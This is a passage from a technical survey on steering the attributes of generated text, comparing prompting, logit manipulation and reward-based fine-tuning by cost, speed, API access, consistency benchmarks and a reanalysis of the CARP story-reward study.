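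Developers can also save money by choosing which pairs to label. If one story is obviously sadder than another, a label adds little. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of choosing pairs. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and favours the pairs expected to be most informative. When the labelling budget was small, it clearly beat the other methods, including the usual random choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reports that selecting pairs reduces the need for human labels, but warns that it can amplify the biases of the human or model judging them.

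### Labels for logit manipulation

Most forms of logit manipulation, including FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, need labelled texts for each attribute. Researchers can download large collections of labelled reviews for sentiment, but no ready-made collection exists for the style of a British rapper.

Ashok and Póczos think this is one reason research has concentrated on sentiment, topic and toxicity. Even when a dataset exists, it may not suit the task. Researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then use them to steer text that resembles news or chat. And if a developer's idea of "toxic" differs from that of the people who labelled the dataset, the labels are hard to change afterwards.

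Their remedy is to have a language model write the labels:

1. Take the prompts on which the system will be used, and let the writing model answer them without any steering.
2. Give a capable language model a description of the attribute, with a few labelled examples if available.
3. Ask it to label each of the answers.
4. Train the classifier on the answers and their labels.

The classifier then learns from the kind of text it will classify, and the developer can redefine the attribute by editing a sentence. Labelling 10,000 texts this way should cost under $100 at the textbook's price for AI feedback. This mostly answers the old objection that logit manipulation requires collecting new data for every attribute.

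The procedure depends on the labelling model detecting the attribute, so it is least reliable for vague or unusual attributes, which also have the fewest ready-made collections. The unsteered model may also hardly ever produce the attribute. If one answer in 200 sounds like a British rapper, 10,000 texts contain only about 50 positive examples. A developer could prompt a model to write more, but if prompting produces good examples, logit manipulation may be unnecessary.

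### Time and memory for each text

Lorandi and Belz timed their twelve systems and listed the memory each one uses. These are some of the results for sentiment:

| System | How it works | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Changes the activations at every token | 37.4 | 1.5 |
| BOLT | Searches for the best biases for each text | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| GeDi | Steers with a small helper model | 2.8 | 9.4 |
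| Llama 2 70B Chat, few-shot | Prompt with two examples | 2.4 | 137.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | Plain instruction | 1.9 | 137.9 |
| Prior CTG | Small model with trained prefixes | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| DExperts | Steers with an expert and an anti-expert | 0.19 | 9.2 |

PPLM and BOLT, the slowest systems, repeat calculations many times for each text. BOLT adds biases to the logits and keeps adjusting them until the text scores well on both the attribute and fluency. With keywords as the target, it took 289 seconds per text. Lorandi and Belz ran it only on their smallest set of openings because the rest would have taken more than ten days.

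Logit manipulation doesn't have to be slow. GeDi and DExperts, for example, need no gradients or searching. However, DExperts' time of 0.19 seconds probably makes it look faster than it is. Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings, and the DExperts paper tested it on texts of at most 20 tokens, so the systems may not all have generated texts of the same length.

The memory figures mostly reflect the size of the model that generates the text. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it needs about 140 GB with or without steering. PPLM needs 1.5 GB because it ran on GPT-2 Medium. Steering Llama 2 with a helper model the size of GeDi's would take only about 1% more memory than prompting it, and prompting a small instruction-tuned model would need little memory. The figures therefore compare a large prompted model with small steered ones. The large model still generated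 text faster than GeDi, presumably on much more powerful hardware.

None of the twelve systems is a small model trained on a reward for the attribute. Prior CTG runs most like one, but it learned its prefixes from labelled texts. A reward-trained model should take the same time and memory to run as a model of the same size without reward training.

Longer prompts also slow generation. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the time per text from 1.9 to 2.4 seconds for Llama 2 and from 1.4 to 3.2 seconds for Falcon 40B Instruct.

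### What commercial services allow

Prompting works with any service that accepts text. The other methods depend on what the provider exposes. A fixed logit bias requires a setting for it, while a method like FUDGE requires the probabilities of many candidate tokens at every step and a way to choose among them. If a service returned a few probabilities per call, a program could request one token at a time, but a 400-token story would take 400 calls, and resending the growing text would add about 80,000 input tokens.

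OpenAI's newest models seem to offer little of this access. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* (2026), the reference for one of its main programming interfaces, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed temperature, token biases and token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and its reasoning can't be switched off. If Microsoft's restrictions still apply, as seems likely, customers can't bias GPT-6 Astra's tokens or read their probabilities.

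Forcing a format is a kind of logit manipulation that suits closed services, because the provider can enforce the format on its own servers without showing customers any probabilities. For example, OpenAI's *Shared* (2026), a reference that covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, describes how developers can define the format of the input that the model writes for a custom tool, which is unconstrained text by default. Enforcing a format can't control attributes such as the sadness of a story.

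Some services offer settings for individual tokens. Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools, lists token biases and token probabilities among its interface settings in 2026, though a listed setting may not work with every model.

Access to preference tuning is shrinking at OpenAI. The company has offered DPO as a service, and recommended it for getting the right tone and style in chat messages. Customers upload preference pairs and can set $\beta$ between 0 and 2. OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if it fails too often. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) sets out a timetable for closing the whole fine-tuning platform:

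- **May 7, 2026:** closed to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- **July 2, 2026:** closed to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- **January 6, 2027:** last day for remaining customers to start new training.

A tuned OpenAI model works only until OpenAI retires its base model. According to OpenAI's *Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the company will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their tuned versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last day allowed could use the result for about a week.

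Microsoft has offered preference tuning separately. In July 2025, it listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as models that customers could tune with DPO, and in spring 2026 it was still promoting the method on its developer blog. Developers who want to keep access to all three methods can download an open model and run it themselves. They can then read and change every logit, train the weights on any reward, and keep the result indefinitely, but they have to supply the hardware and expertise.

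### When tuning a small model pays for itself

Suppose a company wants short sad stories of about 400 tokens each. It can send a large model a long prompt every time, or tune a small model once and send it a short prompt. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of tuning, and let $c_L$ and $c_S$ be the costs per text with the large and the small model. Tuning breaks even after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_L - c_S}$$

texts. For the large model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, with instructions and examples, therefore costs $0.02, and the story costs another $0.02. This leaves out any tokens the model spends on reasoning, which would make it more expensive.

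For the small model, assume $0.20 per million input tokens, $1 per million output tokens and a prompt of 50 tokens. Each story then costs about $0.0004, so the company saves roughly $0.0396 per story. Assume also that tuning takes 5,000 preference pairs, $500 of computing and 40 hours more work than writing the prompt, at $75 an hour. The result depends heavily on who supplies the labels:

| Labels | One-off cost | Stories needed to break even |
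|---|---|---|
| A language model, $0.01 each | $3,550 | 90,000 |
| People, $1 each | $8,500 | 215,000 |
| People, $10 each | $53,500 | 1.35 million |

Most of the one-off cost is the developer's time if an AI labels the data, but if humans do it at $10 per label, labelling accounts for nearly all of the cost.

These break-even points could be higher. OpenAI lets developers mark the part of a prompt that stays the same so that its servers can reuse earlier work on it. Even if this made the long prompt free, the large model would still cost $0.02 per story, and the break-even point with AI labels would rise from 90,000 stories to about 181,000. If no service hosts the tuned model and charges by the token, the company has to rent a machine. At an assumed $1 an hour, that costs $730 a month, so the company needs about 18,000 stories a month just to cover the rent.

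The tuned model also has to stay available long enough to produce 90,000 stories. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. A company that tuned such a model just before receiving six months' notice would have to produce about 500 stories a day to reach that many before the model was retired.

The calculation assumes that both models write equally good sad stories, and most of the saving comes from using a smaller model rather than from tuning. Sending the full 2,000-token prompt to the small model without tuning it would cost about $0.0008 per story. Tuning would then save only $0.0004 per story, and even with AI labels, the company would have to generate about 9 million stories to recover the cost. At these prices, the company should try the long prompt on the small model first and pay for tuning only if the stories aren't good enough.

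## How consistently does each method deliver the attribute?

Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in how their failures are spread across requests. Suppose each produces a sad story 90% of the time. With System A, every story has a 90% chance of being sad, whatever the request. System B always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. If a user samples four stories per request, all four will be sad for 66% of requests with A and for 90% with B. But if one sad story out of four is enough, A succeeds almost every time, while B still fails on a tenth of requests. When a story isn't sad, sampling again will usually fix the problem with A, but with B the user has to change the prompt or the method.

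Consistency across repeated samples is only one kind. A system for writing sad stories should also:

- work when the user words the request differently
- handle other values of the attribute, such as cheerful stories
- make a story slightly sad or very sad on request
- keep the story sad when the user also asks for a formal style
- keep a long story sad to the end

### Repeated samples and rewordings

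Even the best current models sometimes fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, by a model that Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so their failures resemble System A's more than System B's.

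The exam tests answers rather than style. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Only 52 of the prompts test whether a model obeys rules about format or leaves something out. Each group started from a question that at least one recent model got wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), Sclar and colleagues studied in 2023 how paraphrasing or reformatting a prompt affects the outputs of several models. Even trivial changes seemed to matter. In one case, labelling the options of a science test with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models.

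Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' measured sensitivity to the prompt comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve versions of the prompt. On the science test, the usual scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options instead of reading a written answer. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

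Human annotators largely agreed with the LLM judge. Their verdicts also show that the average can stay stable even when the prompt's wording affects individual answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers to all twelve prompts were either all right or all wrong, but for the other 27%, the wording changed the outcome at least once.

A program can check a hard attribute such as word count however the model phrases its answer, so missed synonyms can't explain failures on these attributes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* added nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 tasks. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks but passed all ten versions of only 78.4%. If its failures had been independent and every version equally hard, the second figure would have been about 66%. The failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, as System B's do.

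Three of the nine variants were pure rewordings, and GPT-5 passed these and the original on 90.4% of tasks. Three others added a requirement that didn't count towards the score, and with those the figure was 86.5%. The last three changed the task or the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". Even a small change in a number can matter. Qwen3-8B could fail many tasks it had passed when the word limit rose from 600 to 610.

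Sampling several answers and discarding those that fail a check was the most effective remedy. It made the small Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, otherwise the most reliable open model in the study.

A newer test changes nothing but the wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and sampled three answers for each wording. These are averages for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

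| Instruction | Answers with the exact length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

The position of the number seems to matter more than negative phrasing. The second instruction is negative and worked as well as the first. In a follow-up with nine of the models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. The models' rankings also changed with the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except eight."

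Two details of the set-up lowered these scores. The program counted every visible word, so a heading or an introductory phrase could make an otherwise correct answer fail. GPT-5.5 also ran without reasoning, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words before replying.

Logit manipulation takes the attribute from a classifier or helper model, and a model trained on a reward for one attribute needs no request for it, so neither is sensitive to the wording of an instruction in the way prompting is. Both still depend on how the text begins. Given openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts and Quark each failed to produce a positive continuation more than half the time. These results don't show which method is the most robust overall, because a difficult opening and an awkward instruction are different obstacles.

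### More specific requests

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of increasingly specific attributes. It covers sentiment, personality and features of language, with eight attributes at each level. For sentiment, the first level includes enthusiasm, the second includes celebratory emphasis as a way of showing it, and the third includes using the word "hooray".

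They compared prompting with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's activations as it generates text. PPLM also changes activations, but recalculates the change for every token. One version of activation steering, DiffMean, derives the numbers from the difference between the activations for texts with and without the attribute. Another, RePS, learns them from pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

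GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the attribute, for doing what the user asked and for fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. These are the sentiment scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | General attribute | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
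| Prompt with three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| DiffMean | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades at finer levels, but this applies mainly to activation steering. Prompting averaged around 3 at every level. Activation steering was about as good as prompting at the first level, and sometimes better, but it failed on requests for exact wording. Increasing its strength made the answers worse without reliably producing the requested words. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

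A few examples in the prompt helped with general attributes, but adding more helped little. For exact wording, more examples could lower the score, perhaps because the model copied their incidental features.

SteerEval does not include logit manipulation or reward-based fine-tuning of a whole model. Logit manipulation probably has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to activation steering, because a program can easily force the word "hooray" but needs a good classifier to recognise celebratory emphasis.

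### Degrees of strength and pairs of attributes

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested whether prompts can turn an attribute up and down. They asked three instruction-tuned models for texts at five levels of an attribute, from 0 (none) to 4 (as much as possible). GPT-4.1 compared the resulting texts in pairs, and the researchers used its choices to rank all five. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the requested order:

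$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$d$ is the difference between a text's requested and actual rank, and $n$ is the number of texts, here 5. The correlation is 1 if the texts are in the requested order and −1 if that order is completely reversed. If only two neighbouring texts swap places, the sum of $d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

The models also had to control two attributes at once. For each text, the researchers set the second attribute to a random level and measured whether the first still followed its requested levels. These are the average correlations for stories:

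| Attribute (second attribute) | Model | Alone | With the second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Clarity (politeness) | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
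| | Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.92 |

When each attribute was controlled alone, humour and politeness followed the requested levels well, but clarity was less predictable. When the task was to write an argument, the correlation for clarity was 0.65 for Qwen, 0.52 for Gemma and −0.02 for Llama. Clarity was probably less predictable because low clarity means writing confusingly, which developers train models not to do.

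Adding a second attribute to the prompt interfered with control of the first, even when the second attribute's level stayed the same. With politeness fixed, Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35. The drop varied a lot between models, and Qwen's was often small. Labroo and colleagues tested only medium-sized models, so stronger ones may be better at controlling the attributes separately.

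A high correlation also doesn't mean that the levels are evenly spaced. A model could write four almost equally serious texts and one wildly funny one and still score 1, as long as the judge could put them in order. Logit manipulation allows finer control in principle, because its strength can take any value, though higher values make the text less fluent. Labroo and colleagues applied their test only to prompting, so it can't show whether logit manipulation gives more even steps.

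### Keywords and long lists of demands

Researchers can test hard attributes by adding demands until a model starts to miss them. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models for sentences containing given keywords. GPT-3.5 included every keyword 98% of the time when there were three and 13% when there were fifteen. The type of keyword also mattered. GPT-4 included 92% of ordinary words but only 58% of compounds such as "courthouse", which it often split in two.

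One remedy is to find the missing keywords, have the model write another text that includes them, and then merge the two texts. This raised Llama 2 7B's success rate from 5% to 98% on recipes with fifteen required ingredients. Like resampling, the method needs a way to detect failures, which is easy for keywords but hard for an attribute like sadness.

Newer models also follow instructions less reliably when many apply to the same text. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), three models followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time and about 83% when given five at once. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some pairs of instructions conflicted more than others, and asking for JSON interfered with many of the other instructions.

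Prompts become less reliable as they make more demands, even if each demand is trivial. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing.

Spreading demands over a document makes them much easier for strong models. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked 17 models to write documents with up to 80 requirements, covering content, language, capital letters, emoji, tables and so on. In most tasks, each requirement applied to one section. In the rest, all of them applied to the whole text. The scores are weighted shares of the requirements met:

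| Model | Requirements for separate sections | Requirements for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse on the whole-text tasks, even though these had far fewer requirements. GPT-5 nano did better on them, presumably because it couldn't handle the total number of requirements in the other tasks. Some of the lost points may be unavoidable, because the tasks were built without checking that all the requirements were compatible, and conflicts are more likely when every requirement applies to the same text.

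Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring exaggerates inconsistency, but an LLM judge can be too generous and hide it. Kutomanov describes a test by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten checkable instructions at once. An LLM judge found that 65.7% of the answers met all ten, while a program, which is more reliable for anything countable, found 21.3%.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts before and after reward-based fine-tuning. They trained it with GRPO on tasks like those in their benchmark, rewarding both content and format. Its score rose from 0.42 to 0.82, close to the 0.83 that the much larger Claude Fable 5 averaged on the same tasks. On two outside benchmarks of complex instructions, however, it gained less than one percentage point, so the improvement in consistency barely extended beyond the kinds of demands it was trained on.

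A second version was rewarded only for meeting requirements that a program can check, not for content. It gained 16 points on IFBench, whose requirements resemble those in its training, but lost 1.8 and 0.8 points on the two outside benchmarks. Its typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers consisted of little more than the required words. This is another case of over-optimisation, which counting satisfied requirements would not have revealed. Broader rewards may carry over better, as two other projects that used detailed criteria written by experts reported gains on benchmarks outside their training.

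### Long texts and conversations

Models control length less well as the requested text grows. In story-writing tests in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models, including the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, came reasonably close to targets under 10,000 tokens or 50 sections but wrote too little when asked for more. LongWriter, a model of only 8 billion parameters that was trained specifically to write long texts, was an exception. This suggests that training can help models reach lengths that prompting alone doesn't.

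Other attributes drift while the model writes. Kutomanov's survey describes LongGenBench, which tests models on writing texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens that must meet certain requirements at specific places. Models began to deviate noticeably from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens. At 16,000, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements tied to a place in the text. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

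Models also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. In the SEQUOR test, models had to follow instructions about style, language or format for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. When an instruction was replaced halfway, accuracy returned to its original level but then fell faster than before.

Reminders help models follow instructions in long conversations. In MMMT-IF, another test from the survey, models answered questions about images over 20 turns while requirements accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share they met by 22 percentage points, so much of the difficulty lay in finding instructions scattered through the conversation. For a long sad story, a user could ask for one chapter at a time and repeat the request for a sad tone each time.

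Logit manipulation can also weaken partway through a text. In Air-Decoding, the attribute prefix lost influence over the second half of longer texts. FUDGE doesn't depend on such a prefix because its classifier reads the latest text at every step, but the classifier may steer the text less strongly once the opening chapters are sad enough for the whole story to count as sad. Reward-based fine-tuning has a similar weakness if the reward is a single score for the finished text, because a very sad first half can make up for a second half that isn't sad. A developer who wants a story to stay sad would have to score its parts separately.

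## What happened when readers judged all three methods on the same kind of story?

In 2022, Castricato and colleagues had one group of readers judge stories made with prompting, logit manipulation and reward-based fine-tuning. The researchers prompted GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters, and used the other two methods to steer GPT-2 models with 750 million parameters. They describe the fine-tuned small model as "preferred over a LLM 20x as large". The readers did favour the small model, but they answered a narrower question than that phrase suggests.

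### A reward model built from critiques

The reward came from CARP, short for Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cut the CARP*, trained it on more than 80,000 unpublished stories with 1,378,696 critiques, each attached to a passage. They replaced names with placeholders such as "John0" and masked any run of four or more words that a critique copied from its passage. Otherwise, the model could have matched critiques to passages by their shared words rather than by the critic's point.

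CARP consists of two networks. One turns a passage into a list of numbers, and the other turns a critique into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how well they fit together. It is at most 1, and it is near 0 for lists that have nothing to do with each other. Training takes a batch of $n$ pairs (here 2,048) and teaches the networks to pick out each passage's own critique from all those in the batch, by minimising

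$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between passage $i$ and critique $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned multiplier. A second loss covers the reverse task of picking the right passage for each critique. Suppose a batch has three pairs, $\tau$ is 10, and a passage has a similarity of 0.3 with its own critique and 0.1 with each of the other two. The model then gives the right critique a probability of 79%, and the loss for that passage is 0.24. If all three similarities were equal, the probability would be 33% and the loss 1.10.

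This is called contrastive training. It needs no attribute labels, and the finished model can score a passage against any critique a user types. For Ana's story, a user might type "This is really depressing." Matiana and colleagues showed 200 people nine critiques, including that one, and asked them to choose the ones that suited each of three stories from a set of seven. CARP's scores matched people's choices more closely than GPT-J's did. GPT-J is a base model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers tried both with prompts and with fine-tuning. Seven stories is a small sample, though. The critics also wrote mostly about faults, with a sentiment classifier labelling only 32% of their critiques positive.

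### Training the storyteller

Castricato and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then trained a separate copy for each attribute with PPO. Each copy received the first five tokens of a story it hadn't seen and wrote up to 60 more. The reward was CARP's similarity score for this continuation and a target critique, with a KL penalty. Training changed only the last two layers and took about an hour on one GPU.

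The results were unreliable. For some attributes, the model exploited CARP's scores and its output collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attribute both problems to the many scores in the middle of the range, which make it hard for PPO to distinguish a better continuation from a worse one. In early experiments, the model also often confused extreme violence with humour.

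The sample stories from this version show some shortcuts. Of ten meant to have a good main character, five involve a homeless person or a homeless shelter. Of five meant to have an evil one, three use the word "evil". One of these includes statements that it is about an evil clown and that evil people are never rewarded, but it doesn't tell a story. A reader who has to choose between "good", "neutral" and "evil" will probably still choose the intended label.

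### The repair

The repaired version, CARP CoOp, replaces free-form critiques with a fixed set of labels. (CoOp stands for context optimisation, a method for learning prompts.) Castricato and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They reduced each critique's list of numbers to two and had a clustering program group critiques that lay close together. It found 91 clusters and left out half of the critiques as noise.
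2. They read several critiques from each cluster and named the feature of the story that these had in common, such as horses, food or plot twists. They merged duplicates and discarded unclear clusters.
3. They picked six clusters that were easy to tell apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.
4. For each of the six, they collected 1,000 passages whose critiques lay close to the cluster's centre.
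5. They trained CARP further to predict which of the six labels fits a passage. Trainable vectors, like those in prompt tuning, took the place of the written critique.

The new reward depends on the probability of the wanted label, which separates good and bad attempts more clearly than similarity does. Suppose two continuations have similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 with a critique about fighting. This small difference provides little signal for PPO training. If CARP CoOp gives the same continuations probabilities of 80% and 30% for "fighting", the logarithms are −0.22 and −1.20, a much larger difference.

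The critiques didn't discuss whether characters were good or evil, so that attribute needed other data. Castricato and colleagues started from *Moral Stories*, a collection of 12,000 short narratives about right and wrong actions. They had GPT-J, a language model, write new segments based on it and label each one good, neutral or evil, so the training labels came from a model rather than from people. This gave 17,157 labelled segments, of which they used 1,000 per label.

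### What the readers chose

The comparison covered four systems: GeDi, which steers GPT-2 with a small helper model; prompted GPT-NeoX-20B; GPT-2 trained on the original CARP; and GPT-2 trained on CARP CoOp. Each system wrote 20 segments for each of the nine labels, for a total of 720. Twenty-five people each read 44 randomly drawn segments and picked the label that fitted each segment best, from either the six topics or the three character alignments. The researchers kept the two lists apart because they overlap. Stories about good characters, for example, often centre on family.

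Someone who picks at random gets 17% of the topics and 33% of the alignments right. The last two columns correct for this by assuming that readers either recognise the label or guess evenly among all of them:

| System | Topics correct | Alignments correct | Topics recognised | Alignments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% | 25% | 34% |
| Prompted GPT-NeoX-20B | 48.9% | 46.0% | 39% | 19% |
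| GPT-2 with CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-2 with CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% | 54% | 51% |

By this measure, the prompted model conveyed its topic twice as often as its character's morality, while the CARP CoOp models did about equally well on both. This fits the complaint that prompting a base model is inconsistent. Readers failed to recognise nearly half of the attributes even with the best system.

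CARP CoOp beat the prompted model on every topic except religion. The original CARP beat it on only one of the three alignments, "good". The readers' agreement averaged 0.74. It was 0.62 for GeDi and about 0.77 for each of the other systems, so readers were less sure what GeDi's stories were supposed to be about.

### Which differences exceed sampling error?

The 25 readers made 1,100 judgments in total. Suppose that each reader got a separate random draw from the 720 segments. Two thirds of the segments concerned topics, so each system would have received about 183 judgments on topics and 92 on alignment. If every judgment is independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each based on $n$ judgments, is

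$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

This comes to about 10 percentage points for topics and 14 for alignment. Gaps in bold exceed it:

| Comparison | Topics (margin 10) | Alignment (margin 14) |
|---|---|---|
| CARP CoOp minus GPT-NeoX-20B | **12.6** | **21.5** |
| CARP CoOp minus GeDi | **24.4** | 11.4 |
| CARP CoOp minus CARP | 8.2 | **16.9** |
| CARP minus GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.4 | 4.6 |
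| CARP minus GeDi | **16.2** | −5.5 |
| GeDi minus GPT-NeoX-20B | **−11.8** | 10.1 |

The small model's lead over the large one is therefore unlikely to be luck if the small model was trained on the repaired reward, CARP CoOp. With the original CARP, the lead is only about 4.5 points, and it stays within the margin of error even when the two tests are pooled. Pooling does strengthen the evidence that CARP CoOp beats the original CARP, with a lead of 11 points and a margin of error of 8.

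These margins are probably too small, because each reader's 44 answers reflect that reader's habits and several readers may have judged the same segment. If this halved the effective number of judgments, the margins would grow to about 14 and 20 points, and CARP CoOp would still have a clear lead over the prompted model on alignment but not on topics. If all 25 readers had seen the same 44 segments, each system would have been tested on only about eleven texts.

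The evidence for single labels is even weaker. Each system had about 31 judgments per label, so a gap between two systems of less than roughly 25 points could easily be chance. The exception for religion may be due to chance, and so may some of CARP CoOp's wins on individual topics.

Recruiting more readers would have cost little. Each reader worked for about 18 minutes at $12 an hour, so all 1,100 judgments cost about $90, not counting the recruitment site's fees. Another 75 readers would have cost $270 and halved the margins of error.

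### Were the small model's stories really preferred?

Here, "preferred" means that readers more often chose the label the researchers had in mind. They never compared two stories or rated a story's quality, so a crude story can do well on this test. For example, five of eight sample stories about fighting from the CARP CoOp model contain the word "punched". Their topic is easy to recognize, but someone who wanted a good fight scene might still choose another system.

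The test also resembled the small model's training unusually closely. CARP CoOp learned to tell apart the same six topics that later appeared on the readers' list, and GPT-2 learned to write text that CARP CoOp would sort correctly. A story about a family in a car crash fits both "family" and "accidents", so the reward discourages it. The prompted model received only the label it was meant to convey, so nothing discouraged it from writing stories that also fit other labels. That overlap does no harm if someone just wants a story about family.

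The six topics were among the easiest to separate, so Castricato and colleagues call their results an upper bound "of sorts." Their first example of what a user might want is a sad plot, but sadness was not among the labels they tested. The segments were only a few sentences long, and the openings came from ROCStories, which suited the GPT-2 models trained on it.

The result also depends on which model was prompted. GPT-NeoX-20B is about 27 times the size of the small model, but it was not trained to follow instructions. One of its "neutral" samples starts with a line of dialogue and turns into a reading-comprehension question with options from A to E. An instruction-tuned model would probably convey "fighting" or "family" nearly every time. The study supports the claim that a small model trained for one attribute can convey it more reliably than a much larger base model that is only prompted.

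The comparison is weaker evidence about logit manipulation. On topics, Castricato and colleagues used a pretrained version of GeDi whose helper model had not learned the relevant labels, and it still did better than chance. On alignment, they trained GeDi on the same kind of labelled stories as CARP CoOp. GeDi then scored 10 points above the 20-billion-parameter model and 11 below CARP CoOp, with both gaps within the margin of error. So where both methods had labels, the readers' answers don't show that reward-based fine-tuning beats logit manipulation. The large gap on topics mostly shows how logit manipulation performs without suitable training data.

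### Reward models for stories since CARP

CARP measures how well a passage fits a particular critique. Later reward models for stories learn from choices between whole stories and mostly score overall quality, which the 2022 readers never judged. However, they don't test control over a chosen attribute.

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that its extra votes couldn't come from having been online longer. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. Without this balancing, a small reward model stopped improving at 70% accuracy, even with 1.03 million pairs, and usually favoured the longer story.

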